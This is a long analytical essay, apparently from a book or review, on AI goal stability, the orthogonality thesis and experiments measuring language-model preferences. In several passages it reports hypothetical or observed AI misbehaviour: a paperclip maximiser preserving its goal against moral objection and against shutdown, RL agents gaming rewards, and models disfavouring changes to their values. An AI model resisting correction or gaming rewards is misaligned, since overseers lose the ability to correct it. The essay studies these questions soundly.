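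Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions after a while, so the probabilities of the possible futures can add up to less than one. Researchers usually interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that it could instead represent ignorance, and they replace the single probability distribution with a set of distributions that divide the missing probability among the futures in every possible way. They value a plan by its lowest expected utility over the set. Suppose a plan leads to a future worth 10 with probability 0.5 and one worth 2 with probability 0.3, and the remaining 0.2 could go to either. Expected utility is lowest when all of the 0.2 goes to the worse future, so the plan's value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6.

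An agent that ranks plans by their worst-case expected payoff can compare any two plans, but it can violate independence. Suppose one bet pays 10 if some event happens, another pays 10 if it does not, and the agent has no idea how probable the event is. Each bet is worth 0 in the worst case. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives an even chance of 10 whether or not the event happens, so the mixture is worth 5. An agent that obeyed independence could not value the mixture above both bets.

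Whether the ideal agent still maximizes expected utility depends on what counts as an outcome. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the worst-case value equals an ordinary expected utility if one also counts histories that break off as outcomes and scores each by its worst possible continuation. They call their analysis exploratory and add that interpreting the missing probability as ignorance does not in itself justify assuming the worst.

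## The case that a general intelligence would examine and revise its goals

The arguments so far concern whether a utility function fits an agent's existing preferences. A mind with a broad understanding of the world could also examine its own preferences. If that changed what it valued as an end in itself, a utility function that described it today might not describe it next year, and an agent with an explicit utility function might rewrite that function.

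### Four claims about reflection

People who expect such a mind to revise its goals may be claiming any of the following:

1. It can reflect on its final goals.
2. It will do so.
3. Reflection can change those goals.
4. Reflection will lead different minds to similar goals, or to morally good ones.

None of these claims follows from the one before it. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, the philosopher Totschnig (2020) mentions a woman who has devoted all her efforts to a political cause and gives it up to dedicate her life to her family, and adds that someone else might do the reverse. Both people change their goals, but in opposite directions. Others could examine their goals but never do, or examine them and keep them.

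Anyone who predicts that a capable mind will abandon its original goals has to show that it will reflect on them and that reflection will change them. To conclude that people would be safe from it, they also have to show that reflection leads to good goals.

### Müller and Cannon's argument

Much of the dispute concerns the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom stated in 2012 and which claims that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. In his best-known example, an AI far more intelligent than any person wants only to maximise the number of paperclips, and turns everything into them, including people. The word "almost" allows for a few exceptions, such as a highly intelligent agent whose goal is to be stupid.

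The usual argument that AI might wipe out humanity combines this thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept both premises but object to combining them:

1. An AI that escaped human control would need general intelligence, the kind people have, to a much greater degree.
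2. General intelligence includes the ability to reason about goals.
3. The orthogonality thesis holds only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a goal that one takes as given.
4. The two premises therefore concern different kinds of intelligence, and the conclusion does not follow.

The mistake would be like arguing that no feather is dark because feathers are light and nothing light is dark. One could reply that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon answer that the thesis would then hold for only part of the agent's intelligence, and the rest might still affect its goals.

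Müller and Cannon also ask whether instrumental intelligence alone could make an AI dangerous. A program that only searches for good chess moves has no information about the world beyond the board. Omohundro's chess robot is a threat because it can turn from the game to thinking about its power supply and survival. They describe this as moving between frames, where a frame is whatever an agent treats as relevant to its problem. A foot soldier looks for the best way to carry out an order, while a general has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. An adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

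Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. On the usual account, it could work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, but it could never think that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find this limit arbitrary and see no reason for an AI that can step back this far to stop before considering whether its goal is worth pursuing.

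Müller and Cannon note that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones. This is their answer to four claims that a defender of the usual argument might make: that intelligent agents cannot reflect on their goals, that they can but would not, that they would reflect but never revise their goals, or that they would revise them but not act on the new ones.

This answer shows that a general intelligence can do these things, but not that every general intelligence will. Müller and Cannon take the orthogonality thesis to deny any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. Bostrom's wording is weaker and allows for an agent that is excellent at thinking about goals but still has a terrible one. To rule out a superintelligent paperclip maximiser, Müller and Cannon would need to show that reflection changes such goals in practically every capable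 mind, and that the resulting goals are safe for people. But they allow that a superintelligent being might conclude that human extinction was ethically best. They also accept that AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very great damage.

### How a paperclip maximiser would reflect

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) considers the four suggestions separately. He agrees that a superintelligent agent could reflect on its final goals, because otherwise it would lack an ability that people have. He also agrees that it would act on any goal it adopted, because he defines an AI's goals as whatever it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often it would reflect, and thinks this may depend on its design. He disagrees with Müller and Cannon about whether reflection would change the goal.

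Suppose the paperclip maximiser has read all of moral philosophy and can predict what any ethicist would say about turning a forest into paperclips. Someone asks it whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. To answer, it has to compare the two goals, and its only standard is the number of paperclips. It expects to make a trillion paperclips if it keeps its current goal and a million if it switches, so it doesn't switch.

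This applies the reasoning behind goal preservation to an agent that fully understands the moral objection. The maximiser can agree that switching would be better for the forest, for people and according to every ethical theory it has read, but it has no motive to switch unless it already cares about one of those things.

Häggström finds an ambiguity in Müller and Cannon's complaint that some thoughts are inaccessible to the Go program. They might mean that the program cannot consider whether a claim is true, or that it cannot come to believe the claim. Intelligence can make a false claim harder to believe, such as the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. Whether the program should accept that killing everyone has negative utility, other things being equal, depends on what utility means. If it means games of Go won, the program will correctly reject the claim, since the number of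 wins is one of the things held equal. If it means pleasure minus suffering, the program can accept the claim and carry on with its plans.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser could not rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström replied that a machine that did so never had the goal of maximising paperclips, and that its goal must have been something like maximising paperclips until it found a goal that was worthier by some deeper measure. This reply makes it true by definition that a machine keeps its final goal. If any change shows that we had misidentified the goal, then even after watching a machine make paperclips single-mindedly for ten years, we cannot tell whether it will continue. Häggström concedes that his reply is somewhat circular, because the possibility of stable final goals is part of what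 he is defending.

The result also depends on how the agent values futures in which its utility function has changed. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) distinguishes several designs. A "realistic" agent evaluates such a future with its current function, as the paperclip maximiser does. A "hedonistic" agent uses the function it will have then, so it would adopt one that gives every outcome the maximum score. Both agents maximise expected utility, but only the realistic one has a general reason to protect its goal.

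### What could count against a final goal

A reflecting agent needs some standard for rejecting a final goal. The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. On this view, only an agent's other desires can count against one of its desires. Hume accepted that it is therefore not unreasonable to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. Bostrom says that Hume's theory supports the orthogonality thesis but that the thesis does not depend on it.

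Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* applies a similar idea to machines. If aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make many. We would still eat, do research and plan ahead, because these would help us make more. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same factual questions and could be just as good at answering them.

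Believing that 2 + 2 = 5 would spoil the machine's predictions and designs, whereas a preference for paperclips need not. The machine also has a reason to correct its false beliefs, since they make it worse at producing paperclips, but it has no such reason to stop wanting paperclips. This answers the objection that the reasoning that allows for a brilliant mind that wants paperclips would also allow for one that believes 2 + 2 = 5.

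Rationalists think an agent can also go wrong by ignoring considerations that are reasons for any reasoner, whatever it wants. On this view, the paperclip maximiser would have a reason not to dump factory waste that will poison people, even though it does not care. Müller and Cannon cite Kant, who held that greater rationality brings a better understanding of morality and a stronger motivation to follow it.

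A rationalist can add that Hume's agent already follows one standard it did not choose, because it treats the fact that an action serves its goal as a reason for the action. If that standard applies to every reasoner, others might too. A Humean can answer that an agent that ignored this standard would not be pursuing a goal at all, whereas an agent that ignores other people's pain may pursue its goal very effectively. The Humean's answer is the better prediction of what machines could do, but the maximiser may still be making a mistake when it dumps the waste. Müller and Cannon suggest that defenders of the orthogonality thesis might have to say that no goal is better than any other. The defenders do not have to say this, because a machine that ignores moral reasons would not show that there are none.

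According to Häggström, moral reasons would change the machine's behaviour only if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and any such agent that knew them would act on them. He is sceptical, but admits that most of his argument fails if all three conditions hold. Even then, people might be in danger. Bostrom considered the possibility that the true morality requires as much pleasure as possible, in which case a moral AI might replace us with matter arranged to feel more of it.

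In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung doubts that moral knowledge would guarantee moral action. He discusses a form of moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has some motivation to do it. In a 2020 survey, about 41 per cent of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards internalism, and about 45 per cent accepted or leaned towards the opposite view.

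Dung imagines a professor who writes excellent papers on ethics but feels no inclination to act on them. Internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but they say her judgements are not sincere moral judgements because she lacks the motivation these involve. They could say the same about an AI that calls killing wrong and then kills everyone. Internalism is a view about what counts as a moral judgement, so it does not rule out such an AI.

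### When a goal changes its meaning

Totschnig's main argument for revision is that an agent understands its goal in terms of its picture of the world, so the goal can change when the picture does. This argument does not depend on moral truths. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Steve Petersen, the paperclip maximiser is using up the planet and has to decide whether an object still counts as a paperclip when there is no paper left to clip and nobody to clip it. If it decides that the object does not count, it will stop long before it has converted everything.

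An engineer might try to avoid this problem by specifying the alloy and dimensions. Totschnig replies that technical terms also depend on theories that may turn out to be wrong. The definition of the metre, for example, refers to light, a vacuum and the second. If someone had told us to collect phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought escaped from burning things, we would have to give up or guess what that person would have wanted had they known it didn't exist.

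An agent's ontology is its model of what the world contains. When that model changes, the agent's goal may no longer be well defined. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. For example, an agent might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it no longer has a way to score a state of the room.

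He illustrates the problem with an agent in a corridor that it believes has four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the rightmost square has utility 1 and the others have 0. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

De Blanc looks for a map φ that translates each new square into old ones. If U is the old utility function, the utility of a new square s is U(φ(s)), averaged when φ spreads s over several old squares. To find a good map, his program compares two ways of predicting the effect of a move. One uses the new model directly. The other translates the agent's position into the old model, makes the prediction there and translates the result back. A good map makes the two predictions agree as closely as possible, in both directions, and also makes the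 models agree about what the agent will see.

The table shows the best map from ten runs, with values rounded slightly. The last column applies the map to the goal of standing on the third old square, which de Blanc did not consider.

| New square | Matching old square | Utility if the goal was old square 4 | Utility if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
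| 3 | 2 or 3, equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that wanted to stand at the right end still does so, as expected. An agent that wanted the third square now goes to the fourth, so under the map its goal has become standing one step from the right end. But the old third square was also two steps from the left end, and on that interpretation the agent should stay on the third square. When the corridor had four squares, both descriptions referred to the same square, so the old utility function gave no reason to choose between them. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

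The desire to preserve a goal cannot settle a case like this, because the agent has to choose an interpretation of the goal before it can tell what would preserve it. Defining utility over the agent's own sensations avoids the problem, since these remain available whatever the agent learns about the world. AIXI does this with its reward. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because builders care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for them. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes specifying the valued objects so that the agent can recognise them in the model it learns. The specification would still cause problems if it matched two different things in a later model, or nothing.

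De Blanc's examples support the claim that learning can change what an agent in effect pursues. This can happen without the agent asking whether its goal is worthwhile, and different agents may end up with different goals. How much the goal would change is uncertain. An agent that replaces its theory of metals may still recognise the same paperclips. Totschnig expects a superhuman AI's picture of the world to be much stranger than a new theory of metals, but acknowledges that this is speculative.

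He also makes the bolder claim that a general intelligence would know that a goal gives a reason to act only because of some value behind it, and would therefore refuse to pursue just any goal we gave it. People do ask what purpose a goal such as making paperclips serves. But an agent wants a final goal for its own sake, so demanding a further value behind it assumes that no goal can be final. An AI could know that people justify their goals and still feel no need to justify its own.

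Totschnig considers four possible sources of value: the objective world, reason, the agent's evolution and the agent's own will. He expects an AI to change its original goal whichever is correct. But if value comes from the agent's own will, the agent could seemingly endorse the goal it already has. The Ethics Blog (2022) objects that he is still projecting human self-images onto AI. Totschnig does not claim that reflection would make AI moral, and he concludes that we should give up both the fear of a paperclip maximiser and the hope of a superhuman AI under our control.

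### Whether learning brings moral concern with it

An AI might also acquire good goals as it learns about the world, without reflecting on them. The philosopher Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, describes sensitivity to ethical concerns as a reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features of a situation and respond appropriately. In an abstract in *The Descent of Moral Sentiment*, he notes that foraging animals build models of their surroundings that contain evaluations as well as descriptions.

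Dung quotes Railton's suggestion that this ethical capacity and the capacity to respond to evidence may share a root. The cognitive deficits of psychopaths provide part of the support for this. If Railton is right, engineers could not easily remove an AI's responsiveness to ethics without damaging its general ability to solve problems. Building a general intelligence would then normally, though not always, produce moral concern.

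Dung replies that understanding morality is different from caring about it. A confidence trickster, for instance, may be good at noticing what frightens or comforts people. But the capacity Railton describes includes responding appropriately to what one notices, so his suggestion is already partly about motivation. Whether a learner can acquire the understanding without the concern remains an empirical question. Dung recognises this when he says critics of the orthogonality thesis would have to show that certain abilities require particular goals.

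Dung's evidence that they do not comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to earn a numerical reward. Engineers can train excellent game players on almost any reward, and some of these systems have learned to collect points by going in circles instead of playing as intended. Such cases show that great skill can serve a pointless end within a game. Dung leaves open whether equally varied rewards could produce the ability to handle a wide range of complex tasks in the real world. His argument also assumes that such a system has goals and that the reward determines them.

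Even if learning did produce concern for others, it might be the wrong kind of concern. Greene (2017), replying to Railton, argues that very sophisticated learning can still produce systematically misguided intuitive judgements.

### Changing a goal to gain an advantage

Like Omohundro's defeated military system, an agent may change its goal under pressure. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The captor threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip the captor comes across if it refuses, and promises to build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it obeys. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the maximiser rewrites its goal.

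Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that ordinary bargaining can have the same effect. Suppose an AI gets 10 units of utility if Alice helps it and 2 if she doesn't, and it promises her a reward that would lower its utility by 3. Once she has helped, the AI would do better to keep the reward. Alice foresees this and refuses to help, so the AI gets only 2. Now suppose the AI visibly rewrites its utility function so that breaking a promise lowers its utility by 5. After Alice has helped, it gets 7 if it gives her the reward and 5 if it doesn't, so she can trust it. By its original utility function, the AI ends up with 7 instead of 2.

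Such a change to an AI's utility function makes sense only if it serves the old function, the AI cares how others treat it, and others can see at least part of the new function. A reputation for honesty might make the change unnecessary. Miller and colleagues therefore expect an AI much more powerful than everyone else to keep its goal, and one with a few powerful rivals to alter parts of it. An AI among many close competitors might give up almost all of its original goal for one suited to survival.

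They distinguish a weak orthogonality thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in some environment, while the strong thesis is that such a pairing is possible in any environment. Their examples count against only the strong thesis.

In these examples the agents change their final goals, and fierce competition may even make those goals similar. But no agent asks whether its goal was worth having, and the goals they come to share help them survive without necessarily benefiting anyone else. The changes can still last. In a story by Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximiser gives equal weight to its programmers' wishes so that they won't turn it off, and it no longer wants to ignore those wishes once it is powerful enough to do so.

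### Agents without one exact goal

One reason the paperclip maximiser keeps its goal so firmly is that it has only one and can state it exactly. Totschnig reports a common argument that any rational agent must have a well-defined goal, because otherwise it would do nothing or act arbitrarily. The applicant with a preferential gap between Leeds and Cork is a counterexample. She has no complete ranking, but she has reasons to take either job and to refuse a lower salary.

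Decision theory does not require goals to stay fixed. Müller and Cannon cite Vassend, who observes that nothing in the formal theory prevents an agent from updating its utility function while leaving its probabilities unchanged. He was puzzled that other writers had neglected this possibility.

Suppose two machines each run a paperclip factory. One wants only paperclips. The other also wants the townspeople to be healthy and its workers to trust it, with no fixed weights for these aims. Both learn that the factory's waste is making people ill. The first machine considers how the illness will affect production. The second has conflicting aims and can use each to examine the others. It may notice that it values paperclips mostly because people find them useful, and stop wanting them for their own sake. A Humean can accept this, because the machine has used some of its desires to reject another.

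If the machine started with definite weights for its three aims, a defender of fixed goals could rightly say that one utility function covered them all from the start, and that the machine merely discovered what that function implied. If it had no such weights, it had to decide how much each aim mattered, just as an agent with cyclic preferences has to decide which preference to reverse. Vague goals also leave something to decide. Bostrom and others accept that an AI with a goal such as serving humanity would have to learn what the goal means.

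People have many goals, most of them vague, so it is hard to know what changes in their goals show about other minds. Häggström suggests that this flexibility may come from confusion about what we want. Totschnig thinks that at least some of these changes come from a new view of what is valuable. Dung points out that people do not revise their drives to eat and breathe, which may be the closest human equivalent of an AI's final goal.

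The woman who left politics for her family probably cared about both all along. A stronger example for rationalists would be someone who gave up a final goal that didn't conflict with anything else she wanted. Such a person would be very hard to identify, because people want so many things. Human experience is therefore good evidence that minds with several loosely defined goals can revise them, but we can infer little from it about a mind with one exact goal.

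It also leaves open whether different minds would end up with similar goals. Häggström, following a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, treats an agent's changing goals as a path and asks where such paths end. If the orthogonality thesis is right, a path can end almost anywhere. If reflection leads every capable mind to one true morality, all paths end in the same place. There could also be a moderate number of endpoints, with an agent's starting goals determining which one it reaches, or there could be no endpoints, in which case its goals would never stop changing.

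According to Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives significant weight to the possibility that only some goals remain stable when powerful AI systems reflect on them, and that goals friendly to people may not be among them. One possible reason is that a system retraining itself might be able to check only goals that concern its own sensory data.

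## Whether language models' choices fit a utility function

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text and usually trained further to act as an assistant. Developers do not normally build one around a stated utility function over events in the world, so whatever preferences it has come from its training. Researchers can therefore use language models to test the claim that capable systems become coherent without anyone designing them that way. If the claim is right, more capable models should choose more consistently. For the resulting utility function to matter for safety, the preferences researchers measure must also affect what a model does in its ordinary work.

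### Forced choices between 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones on 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. They presented two outcomes at a time, asked the model which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and also asked it with the order swapped.

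The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, which is too many to ask about each repeatedly, so a program chose which pairs to ask about. It started with a random selection and fitted provisional utilities to the answers. It then concentrated on pairs of outcomes that had similar provisional utilities and had appeared in few comparisons.

A model may choose a horse over a kayak in 15 answers out of 20. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms have no place for such a result, because they assume that an agent either prefers one option or does not. Mazeika and colleagues used a random-utility model, which treats an outcome's utility as varying from one answer to the next. Each outcome o has a normal distribution of utilities with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o). If the utilities of x and y vary independently, the probability of choosing x is

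P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Suppose the horse has a mean utility of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the kayak has a mean utility of 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.8. The means differ by 0.6, and the square root of the summed variances is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. Since Φ(0.6) is about 0.73, the language model should choose the horse in about 73 per cent of its answers. If the horse's mean were 2.4, the figure would be 98 per cent.

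A computer searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the recorded choices. The researchers then test these values on pairs left out of the search, because a function with two adjustable numbers for every outcome could fit the choices used in the search well without predicting any others.

Utilities fitted to a language model's choices get their scale from how reliably the model chooses one outcome over another, not from choices between lotteries as von Neumann and Morgenstern's do. A separate test is needed to find out whether the fitted utilities also predict the model's choices between lotteries.

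### How the choices changed with capability

Mazeika and colleagues compared the models by their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Models with higher scores gave more decisive answers, which the researchers treat as a sign of completeness. These models also had fewer cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Among randomly sampled sets of three outcomes, the largest models' preferences were cyclic less than 1 per cent of the time. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible combinations of choices are cyclic. For higher-scoring models, the fitted utilities also predicted unseen choices more accurately.

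The researchers also tested lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They fitted a utility to each lottery as if it were one more outcome, and compared it with the lottery's expected utility. The average difference shrank as models became more capable, both when the probabilities were given and when the models had to supply them. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election came close to the expected utility over the individual candidates. These results show that more capable models come closer to expected utility, but don't establish that they obey the axioms.

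The researchers also tested whether models value things as means to an end. They wrote 20 short scenarios, each with two starting points and two endings. If the endings are worth 1 and 0, and the starting points lead to the better ending with probabilities 0.7 and 0.2, the starting points should be worth 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models' utilities fitted this pattern better. The fit was much worse when the researchers used implausible probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely, so the method does not automatically produce a good fit.

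The researchers also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a Boston museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time, which shows that the utilities carry over to a different form of question. But the models were still only reporting what they would choose, and in up to 40 per cent of answers they named something else.

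Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the fitted utilities from the models' internal activity, though this alone does not show that the models use those utilities to choose. The researchers conclude that value systems have emerged in language models in a meaningful sense.

The utilities of different models became more alike as the models became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because developers train them on much of the same text. If so, the models may have become consistent by learning the evaluations people commonly express in writing. None of the three routes to coherence that Grace describes works this way, because a model learning from text need not lose anything when its preferences conflict.

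Some of the measured preferences are ones no developer would have chosen. The researchers fitted a curve of the form a·ln(N) + b to the utility of saving N lives in each of several countries, and used the curves to calculate exchange rates. By this calculation, GPT-4o would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They add that the same model may deny preferring one country's people when asked directly. When it does, its stated and measured preferences conflict, and the curve's good fit does not show which will predict its actions.

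### Delayed rewards and changes of value

One result fits the picture of increasing coherence less well. The researchers had models choose between $1,000 now and various sums after delays of up to 60 months. As models became more capable, their choices fitted a hyperbolic curve better and an exponential curve worse. Under exponential discounting, each month of delay reduces a sum's value by the same proportion. Under hyperbolic discounting, the value of a sum delayed by n months is the sum divided by 1 + kn, where k is a constant, so early months reduce the value by a larger proportion than later ones.

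If k = 0.1, a reward of $1,500 in six months is worth 1,500/1.6, or about $938, so the agent takes $1,000 now. If both rewards are 24 months further away, the $1,500 is worth 1,500/4, or $375, and the $1,000 is worth 1,000/3.4, or about $294, so the agent prefers the $1,500. The agent might pay to reserve the larger reward and, two years later, pay again to switch to the smaller one. This is a money pump like Yudkowsky's switch. The experiment did not test for such reversals, because one of the rewards was always immediate, but a model that applied the same curve at every date could reverse its preferences in this way.

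Mazeika and colleagues also tested something close to goal preservation. They took pairs of outcomes, x and y, where the model gave x the higher utility. They then described a future in which the model preferred y to x, and had the model rank this future among the other outcomes. Larger models gave lower rankings to futures that reversed their stronger preferences.

Omohundro's argument would predict this pattern, but it only concerns how models rank descriptions. The researchers say it does not show that present-day models actively resist changes to their values. They changed the preferences of one small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, without difficulty. Training it on about 10,000 questions raised the share of test questions on which its choices matched those of a simulated citizens' assembly from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent.

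### What averaging over the order of options conceals

When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. The researchers average over both orders, so this counts as an even split. They argue that answering "A" is a learned way to express indifference. GPT-4o chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. Across many models, averaging also made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices.

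The averaging is reasonable for estimating a ranking, but it removes a kind of inconsistency from the data. If we take the answers as actual choices, GPT-4o would exchange $3,000 for the car when the car was listed first. Suppose it also answered "A" in both orders when the sum was $2,900. A trader could then offer $2,900 for the car, listing the money first, and the model would accept and end up $100 worse off, but the averaged data would show only a tie in each comparison.

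The answers also don't establish that GPT-4o was indifferent. To rule out a preferential gap, the researchers would have had to improve one option only slightly, as with the extra £500 on the Leeds salary. An increase from $3,000 to $10,000 could be large enough to determine the choice even if there was a gap.

The random-utility model cannot detect a gap either, because noise can produce the same choices. Suppose $3,000 and the car both have a mean utility of 0, and $3,500 has a mean of 0.1, with almost no variation in the utility of money. If the car's standard deviation is 1, the formula predicts that the language model will choose $3,500 over the car only 54 per cent of the time, but will nearly always choose $3,500 over $3,000. An agent with a gap between the car and both sums could make the same choices. Since the prompt allows only "A" or "B" as an answer, a language model that could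 not rank the options could not say so.

Other changes to the wording had little effect on the rankings. For GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, the fitted utilities correlated strongly across seven languages, different option labels, and prompts with and without typos. They also stayed stable when the question followed a long passage of unrelated software code. The rankings therefore don't depend on one particular phrasing, although answers near a tie may.

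### Improving an outcome step by step

Checking whether preferences stay consistent when an outcome gets better or worse is a harder test than fitting a fixed set of choices. For example, someone who prefers a modest new library to a free concert, and an excellent library to the modest one, should also prefer the excellent library to the concert. If she prefers the concert to the excellent library, her preferences are cyclic.

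Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, applied this test to outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each outcome by varying one feature, which gave a ladder of seven steps. People reviewed the ladders and had 35 revised. GPT-5.5 then checked the order of the steps, and 100 of 146 ladders passed.

The researchers compared every step of every ladder with 30 fixed outcomes, 20 times each, with each option first in half of the trials. One ladder and one fixed outcome give seven win rates, p₁ to p₇, where p₁ is the proportion of trials in which the model chose the worst version. The main test requires that

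p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇.

A curve that rises from 0.10 to 0.50 over the first four steps and then dips to 0.48 fails, even if it later rises again. Each model produced 3,000 curves, and its monotonicity score is the percentage that pass. The table shows the scores of the six models tested both with and without reasoning, a stage in which the model writes out its thinking before it answers.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
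|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (standard) | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Reasoning raised the score of every GPT-5.4 model but lowered GLM-4.5's. Scores did not rise steadily with model size. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the larger standard GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning stage, scored 60.0 per cent, slightly above standard GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues caution that developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

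Despite the low scores, the models did not choose at random. When choosing directly between two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97 per cent of the time on average. A smooth curve that only rose or only fell accounted for about 93 per cent of the variation in win rates. For about 95 per cent of the ladders, a version's position also helped predict choices that the researchers had held back. The models could tell which library was better, but this did not reliably carry over to comparisons with the concert. Chance variation between repeated answers probably explains little of the failure, because the researchers set the models to give their most probable answer each time.

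A high score can also be misleading, because a curve of seven zeros never falls and so passes the test. A model that ignored every improvement could therefore score 100 per cent. Opus 4.6, which had the highest score, has nearly flat average curves. A statistical test found a trend in only 58 per cent of its curves with reasoning, compared with 86 per cent for GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning. Reasoning reduced the proportion of curves with a detectable trend in all three GPT-5.4 models, so some of their apparent gain in consistency may come from responding less to the improvements.

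A flat curve is sometimes reasonable, since someone who would choose a cure for cancer over any library should choose the cure at every step. The most informative curves are those where the improvement should change the choice, but the overall score does not separate them from the rest.

Monotonicity varied with the subject. When models answered without reasoning, it averaged 68 per cent for outcomes about life and species and 38 per cent for those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in the text they learned from. But the life and species category has only four ladders, personal freedom has three, and religion, where scores were also low, has one.

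The results conflict less with Mazeika and colleagues' than they first appear to. Three outcomes drawn at random from a list that includes kayaks and asteroids will usually be far apart in value, so a model with a rough ranking will seldom have circular preferences among them. Neighbouring steps on a ladder are close in value, so the same model can easily reverse them. Models' rankings may therefore predict most choices between very different outcomes without meeting the axioms. It is less clear whether more capable models have finer rankings, because Mazeika and colleagues found an improvement with scale among models released by 2024, while Ajayi and colleagues found none among a smaller set of more recent models.

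### Gambles and shared money

Questions about gambles can test independence and continuity as well as the ordering of outcomes. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, wrote questions for each of the four axioms and measured how often models complied. Models complied more often when they reasoned before answering. Some questions state a clear goal, and success on those shows that a model can serve a goal it was given, not that it has stable preferences of its own.

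The researchers examined Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in more detail. With reasoning on, it chose between a certain sum and a gamble almost exactly by expected money, switching from one to the other at the point where their average payoffs were equal. For example, it would take a 10 per cent chance of $100, worth $10 on average, over a certain $5. The axioms permit this but do not require it, as Bernoulli's logarithmic utility shows. The model's answers look like correct solutions to textbook problems, so they may be better evidence of its arithmetic than of its preferences.

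It also strongly preferred a bet with a known even chance of winning to one with an unknown chance. An agent that judges plans by their worst case, like Wyeth and Hutter's, would do the same. But an expected-utility maximiser that thought the bets equally good could choose either, so a test to distinguish the two kinds of agent would have to add a little to the unknown bet's prize.

The model's attitude to risk depended on the prompt. When the researchers gave it a fearful role, it stopped gambling almost entirely, even when the gamble was worth far more on average. An observer could fit one utility function to the neutral model and another to the fearful one. A single function could cover both only if the assigned role counted as part of every outcome, and then the choices made in one role would not help the observer predict choices in another.

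Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found similar flexibility when models divided money between themselves and someone else. Most models favoured equal shares. The researchers described the choices with a standard formula for inequality aversion, in which a player who has more than the other values a division at

own payoff − β × (own payoff − other's payoff).

Suppose a player divides $10. If β is 0.6, keeping everything is worth 10 − 0.6 × 10 = 4 and an equal split is worth 5, so the player splits the money. If β is 0.4, keeping everything is worth 6, so the player keeps it all. By this kind of measure, the models disliked inequality more than people in similar experiments do. But when Cook and colleagues hid the social context of the task, the models moved towards maximising payoffs.

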